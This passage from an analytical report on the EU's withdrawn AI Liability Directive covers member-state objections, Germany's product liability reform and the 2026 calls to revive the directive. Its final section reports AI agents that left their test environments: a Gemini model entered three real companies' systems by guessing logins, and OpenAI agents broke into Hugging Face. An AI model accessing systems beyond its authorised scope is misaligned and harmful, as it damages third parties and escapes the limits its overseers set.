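The Council's compilation of 17 October contains contributions from 14 member states. France took the firmest position, writing that the negotiations should not resume. It argued that French courts can already order parties to produce evidence and can presume a causal link, and that the new PLD would cover many victims without proof of fault. It also criticised the rule that removed the presumption for high-risk systems if the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise, because a claimant might obtain an inconclusive expert report and then have neither the presumption nor proof.

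Czechia said it was hard to judge whether the rules were necessary without any experience of such cases. It added that Czech law imposes liability without fault for damage from the operation of a business, so new rules on fault could distract victims from a better claim. This second argument is good for Czechia but does not apply to Germany, which has no comparable general rule. The first has the same weakness as Germany's argument from experience in 2020, since victims without proof rarely sue. To address this, the Netherlands suggested that member states hold workshops on concrete cases to find out what problems the directive would solve.

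Denmark wanted to limit the AILD to high-risk systems, partly to reduce the overlap with the PLD. It also feared that suppliers of other systems would otherwise feel obliged to adopt safeguards that the AI Act requires only for high-risk ones. But a claimant would first have had to prove that the supplier had breached a duty that applied to it, so the presumption alone would not have extended the high-risk duties to other systems. Cautious companies might still have followed them.

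Belgium shared the aim but thought the system too complicated for the small benefit it gave victims. It would have preferred specific AI rules within the PLD. One of its technical objections was that deployers who fail to monitor a system could easily rebut the presumption that this failure influenced the output, because monitoring starts only after the system has produced an output. That is true of a single bad output, but if a system gives warning signs over several days, better monitoring could have led the deployer to switch it off before it produced the harmful output.

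The Netherlands feared that the directive would make proof harder than it was under existing Dutch law. It gave the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair, either because the AI failed to recognise the chair or because the steering mechanism failed after the AI had recognised it. A parent would have to establish which had happened before they could rely on the presumption. Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit, and Sweden wanted the presumption removed because Swedish judges assess evidence freely. Croatia accepted the presumption, and Italy was willing to accept it as long as it did not in effect create strict liability.

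Germany is not among the 14. It may have commented later, since the Council circulated another version on 30 October, which the Austrian Parliament's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists without naming the contributors. A missing contribution can have many causes, from a late reply to a disagreement between ministries, so it does not show whether Buschmann's ministry supported the directive. Austria proposed a right to information under substantive law, which is close to what the German delegation suggested for the PLD in December 2022. That makes the idea less unusual, but it is not evidence of the German position in 2024.

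### The shortened Article 4

Hungary tried to rescue the file by simplifying it. In the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024), dated 25 October, the presidency cut Article 4 from seven paragraphs to three. It made the following changes:

- It removed the reference to a "duty of care", which Belgium and France had criticised as a definition of fault in a directive that was supposed to leave fault to national law.
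- It deleted the words "reasonably likely" from the condition that the fault had influenced the output.
- It deleted the separate provisions for high-risk systems, including the lists of breaches by providers and deployers.
- It deleted both the defence that the claimant could obtain enough evidence and the "excessively difficult" test for other systems.
- It let member states decide whether the presumption should apply to people who use AI privately.

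The new draft would have removed the vague "excessively difficult" test and the narrower list of breaches for high-risk systems, both of which the Bundesrat had criticised in 2022. In the lift example, the building operator could no longer have avoided the presumption by pointing to logs and experts available to the visitor.

Some of the simplification was only apparent. The presidency also deleted the condition that the claimant prove the output caused the damage, but explained that a recital would preserve the requirement, so the parent with the vacuum cleaner would have been no better off. With "reasonably likely" gone, the presidency's summary of its changes named no other standard for how likely it had to be that the fault influenced the output, and courts would have had to find one themselves.

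The larger difficulty was that most of the complicated conditions protected defendants. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Low bar for causal link in AI-related damage claims on the table*, an article for the news service MLex, that the new text would make it much easier for claimants to obtain the presumption. The shorter provision addressed governments' complaints about complexity but gave those worried about the burden on companies more reason to object. Denmark, for example, had asked for a directive limited to high-risk systems, but the new presumption treated all AI systems alike.

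### The November meeting and the change of minister

The working party discussed the paper on 11 November. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* that a large share of the member states said they saw no added value in the AILD. France, Italy and Denmark were particularly vocal in trying to end the work. Governments doubted that there was a legal gap to fill, still found the provisions too complex, and asked whether it would be better to wait until the overlapping laws applied. Italy had been willing to keep the presumption only a month earlier. The looser draft may have confirmed its fear of disguised strict liability, but Bertuzzi does not give Italy's reasons.

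Buschmann had left office four days before this meeting. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had dismissed Christian Lindner, the finance minister and FDP leader, on 6 November, and the coalition had collapsed. Volker Wissing, the minister for transport and digital affairs, left the FDP to stay in the government and also took over the justice ministry.

Most member states had already expressed opposition in May, so the change of minister does not explain the opposition in Brussels, although the two events are close in time. Nor does it show what instructions the German officials had from Buschmann or Wissing on 11 November. Bertuzzi does not name Germany among the countries leading the opposition. It may have supported the proposal, opposed it quietly or had no settled position.

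### The BDI's appeal to the ministry

On 10 December the presidency issued an update that, according to Baker McKenzie (2024), effectively confirmed that the proposal was still under consideration.

German business had been divided over the proposed directive since at least the summer of 2024. In June, the association of German AI companies said the EU needed to harmonise liability rules for AI to spare German and European AI companies a competitive disadvantage, according to *Einführung der Europäische Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2024) in the Lobbyregister, the public register of lobbying at the Bundestag and the federal government. The association urged the government to work "weiter" for this at EU level. The word can mean "continue to" or "further", so it is only weak evidence that the association thought the government already agreed. The ZVEI, which represents the electrical and digital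 industry, saw no relevant liability gaps for products with AI components, according to the Lobbyregister's *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024).

In a paper of 4 December, *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked the federal government to press in the Council for an end to the negotiations. It argued that companies should first apply the AI Act and the new PLD, and that the EU should add rules only if a later evaluation showed a need. The BDI sent the paper a week later to the justice ministry and the ministries for digital affairs, the environment and the economy, according to the Lobbyregister's *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* (2024). Wissing headed two of the four ministries by then.

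The BDI also argued that German courts could already reach fair results through producer liability and the secondary burden of allegation. Producer liability does not help against deployers. The secondary burden of allegation requires a defendant who knows what happened inside its own business to give details rather than simply deny the claim. This can help against a deployer, but only after the victim has sued, and it does not settle whether the deployer's carelessness changed what the AI system did. The two tools therefore leave much of the gap that the AILD was meant to close.

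If the negotiations continued, the BDI wanted claimants to have to show that their claim was probable, not merely plausible, before they could see any evidence. It wanted courts to fine a company that ignored a disclosure order instead of presuming that it had breached its duty, and it said no company should have to reveal its algorithms or its complete training data. It wanted the presumption in Article 4 to apply only to high-risk systems. It also insisted on keeping the reference to duties of care and the exceptions in paragraphs 4 and 5, all of which the presidency had deleted six weeks earlier.

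## The withdrawal in 2025 and the rules that apply since

On 11 February 2025 the European Commission adopted its work programme for the year and listed the AILD among the proposals it intended to withdraw. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would assess whether to put forward another proposal or choose another approach, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

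The decision was not yet final. Maroš Šefčovič, who had co-signed the Commission's reply to the Bundesrat in 2023, presented the programme in Strasbourg the next day. According to Kroet's *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, he called the list an invitation to debate. The Parliament and the Council could still persuade the Commission to keep a proposal if they showed they could do extensive work on it in the coming year. That did not happen, and the Commission formally withdrew the AILD with a notice in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025. The Parliament or the Council could have challenged the withdrawal before the European Court of Justice, but Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), expected such a challenge to fail unless the Commission had given inadequate reasons.

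### Why the Commission gave up

The official reason for the withdrawal fits what had happened in the Council. Most member states had expressed major reservations in May 2024, and in November many saw no added value in the directive. Frattone also thought the directive's future had not looked promising before February.

The Parliament was slow too. Axel Voss, its lead negotiator on the file, planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, with a committee vote in January 2026 and a plenary vote in February. On that timetable, the Parliament and the Council could not have agreed on a text in 2025 even if the governments had been enthusiastic. Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing the work, but a presidency can only keep a proposal on the agenda and still needs other governments to vote for it.

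The Commission's turn to simplification is the most likely reason it withdrew the proposal. It presented the whole work programme as a way to reduce administrative burdens, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that week that "we have to cut red tape". Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, also attributes the withdrawal to this drive. Deadlock alone does not explain it, because the Commission could have left the proposal pending. Šefčovič said that some proposals are stuck for many years.

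The proposal was easy for the Commission to give up because most governments didn't want it. Simplification does not explain why the Commission chose this proposal in particular, since it was evidently not dropping everything that industry disliked. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed the decision but complained to IAPP about how many other digital measures remained in the programme.

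Voss told IAPP that the explanation "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists" who saw any liability rules as a threat to their business models. Industry did want the directive withdrawn. Technology lobbyists in Brussels argued that the revised PLD already covered the problem, and in December the BDI had asked the German government to press for an end to the negotiations. But Voss was guessing at the motive, and he cited no meeting or document to show that lobbying had changed the Commission's mind. Lobbying may also have worked through national governments, several of which argued, like the BDI, for waiting until the new laws applied. In that case, industry pressure would help explain the resistance in the Council rather than compete with it as an explanation for the withdrawal.

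The weakest explanation is the speech US Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris on the day the Commission adopted the programme. Vance criticised European regulation and promised American support for "pro-growth AI policies". The Commission is very unlikely to have drafted its annual work programme that same day, and the governments' opposition had been public for three months. Frattone allows that US opposition may have influenced the Commission. American pressure before the summit might have made it keener to show restraint, but the date of the speech is not evidence of that.

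### Reactions in the Parliament and in Germany

Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, called the plan a "strategic mistake". He had only just begun consulting industry on the scope of the rules. He told Kroet that 27 different national systems would now govern AI liability, which would suffocate European start-ups and benefit only the largest technology companies. He also rejected the idea that the AI Act made the directive unnecessary, since the directive would have applied only after an AI system had caused harm.

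The Parliament's internal market committee disagreed. In May 2025 it published an opinion that called adopting an AI liability directive premature and unnecessary at this stage, and it asked the legal affairs committee, which was responsible for the file, to propose rejecting the directive. Some members of the internal market committee still wanted harmonised rules, and members of the legal affairs committee had disagreed in December 2024 about whether harmonisation was needed. Šefčovič had asked for a sign that the legislators could make progress, but the Parliament was too divided to give one.

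Voss was right that national laws would continue to differ, but the AILD would have removed only some of the differences. Frattone points out that companies would still have needed experts on each country's tort law, and concludes that the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses. But Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told IAPP that victims of discrimination by an AI system can still sue under national law, and that national differences do not usually change the outcome much.

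Craddock's point is less reassuring when the claimant needs information that only the company has. Frattone cites a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a private company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret. The case shows how hard it can be to find out why a system produced a particular score, although it was not an ordinary claim for damages.

Neither Kroet nor IAPP quotes Buschmann or the German government on the withdrawal, but both were writing about Brussels, so this is weak evidence that neither commented. Buschmann had been out of office for three months, and Germany was less than two weeks from a general election, so neither he nor the outgoing government had much reason to comment. Voss is German, but he spoke as a member of the European Parliament, so his criticism is not evidence of the government's view.

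### Germany's new product liability law

After the election, Stefanie Hubig, a Social Democrat, became justice minister under Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Her ministry's main task in this area was to put the revised PLD into German law by 9 December 2026. It published a draft on 11 September 2025 and, according to heise online's *Justice Ministry*, intended to adopt the directive "1:1". State governments and associations had until 10 October to comment, four days after the formal end of the AILD. Hubig said consumers' claims should not depend on whether a faulty AI or a loose screw had caused the damage. The German government had made a similar argument in 2020 against special liability rules for AI.

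The cabinet adopted the bill on 17 December 2025, as Mondaq notes. heise online's *Update for liability law* lists objections to the bill's evidence rules: the ZVEI and the engineering association VDMA feared that companies would have to reveal source code and design data, while the chambers of commerce and the German Bar Association saw a de facto reversal of the burden of proof for complex products. Hubig replied that products were becoming more complex and that she wanted to make it easier for people to prove damage. The disputed rules came from the new PLD, which another association, the BDI, had cited a year earlier as a reason to abandon the AILD.

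They had little chance of changing them, because the PLD generally does not let member states provide more or less protection than it does. In its opinion of 30 January, the Bundesrat (2026) drew attention to the burden on manufacturers, especially component makers, and on businesses that would become liable for the first time.

In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the Bundesregierung estimated that disclosure requests would cost business a total of only about €26,000. It assumed about 1,000 requests a year, each taking a company 40 minutes. That time is hard to believe for the training records of an AI system, particularly if lawyers must first work out which parts are trade secrets, though it may be enough for simpler documents such as a ladder's test certificate.

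The Bundestag held its first reading on 4 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany*. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the final vote for 8 October, and the coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed that the Bundestag had passed the law that week. On 1 December, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the law would apply from 9 December, the last day the directive allows. The legal affairs committee examined the bill before the vote, so details of the final law may differ from the government's version.

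#### What injured people gain

The bill gives a person harmed by a defective AI system the PLD's no-fault claim against the manufacturer, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The bill covers damage to property used both privately and for work, such as a laptop, but not damage to data with the same mixed use. The reform also removes the €500 deductible and the €85 million liability cap, as DIHK's *Product liability extended* explains.

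Some provisions suit AI particularly well. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers that can still update their software are also responsible for defects caused by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. They can no longer defend themselves simply by showing that the system worked properly when they sold it.

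Manufacturers keep one important defence. They are not liable if nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the relevant time. For a manufacturer that keeps control of its software, this is when the product leaves its control, so the defence narrows as knowledge advances. It could still succeed where a system behaves in a way no developer could have foreseen. This kind of case led the Bundesrat's environment committee to ask for strict liability in 2022.

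The evidence rules follow the PLD, so they omit the pre-lawsuit right to information that the German delegation proposed in December 2022. The delegation had also worried about companies that never keep the required records. According to Mondaq, a court may order a defendant to compile a new document from data it already holds, but this does not help if the company never logged what its system did. The explanatory notes still exclude pure source code from the definition of software, which the delegation had also criticised. The rules do more to meet the Bundesrat's request for protection against outsiders learning trade secrets in court, since German judges will be able to restrict who reads the documents and who attends the hearing.

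Few people will benefit from the new law at first, because it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1989 act still governs older products.

#### What still depends on ordinary tort law

The new law does not change other claims, above all those against deployers. A deployer can count as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the product or changes it substantially, which might include retraining a system for a purpose the original manufacturer never assessed. Otherwise, an injured person suing a deployer still has to rely on section 823 of the Civil Code.

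The visitor injured by the lift would therefore have no stronger claim against the building operator who neglected the door sensors. She could sue the manufacturer of the safety controller if the controller came onto the market after the cut-off date. But if the controller worked as designed and the accident happened only because nobody had recalibrated the sensors, the controller may not have been defective, and then the manufacturer would owe her nothing.

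German law deals with this differently in road traffic. In one of the government's examples, a self-driving car crashes because its navigation service fails. The car's manufacturer and the navigation provider are liable, and so is the car's keeper under the Road Traffic Act. The victim can claim from the keeper's motor insurer, which then seeks repayment from the companies. No comparable general rule covers the operator of an AI system in a lift or a warehouse.

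The PLD also still doesn't cover companies' own losses, purely financial loss or violations of privacy. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), for example, the bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. A business that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. To recover the money, the customer would usually have to rely on the contract.

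### Calls to revive the directive in 2026

Liability became an issue again in 2026 after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). In one of them, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

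Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, repeatedly said at an AI summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) asked Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, whether it was enough. Benifei replied that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating their victims, and that the withdrawal of the AILD had left the problems of proving fault and causation unsolved.

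Members of the European Parliament also called on the Commission to revive the AILD. In a plenary debate on 22 October, Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal. He said that the Commission had supported the directive, but that there had been "big reluctance by the Council" and the Parliament and the Council had not been expected to agree soon. He also said that the AI Act and the revised PLD already cover certain aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). His defence nearly repeated the Commission's explanation of February 2025, although the Parliament had never reached a position for the Council to agree or disagree with.

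The debate split the centrist parties that support von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer responsible. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, accused the Greens and Social Democrats of living on a "different planet" and said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But Voss, from the same political group as Kokalari, proposed an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements.

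Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because someone hurt by a defective AI product will soon have much the same claim as someone hurt by a defective charger. But the victims of the test incidents were companies, which cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. The German bill also exempts a manufacturer that has neither marketed the product nor put it into service, and a model still in testing may well fall under that exemption.

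The 2022 version of the AILD would have helped hacked companies only a little more. They could have relied on it, but a general-purpose model in a security test would probably not have counted as a high-risk system. A hacked company would therefore most likely have had to prove the developer's breach of duty without seeing the developer's records. To help these companies, the EU would need a new law closer to van Sparrentak's proposal than to the directive that Agius Saliba wanted back.

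Kokalari's reliance on the AI Act is also problematic because she had led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that, Stanciuc reports, cut back the Act and delayed a core part of it.
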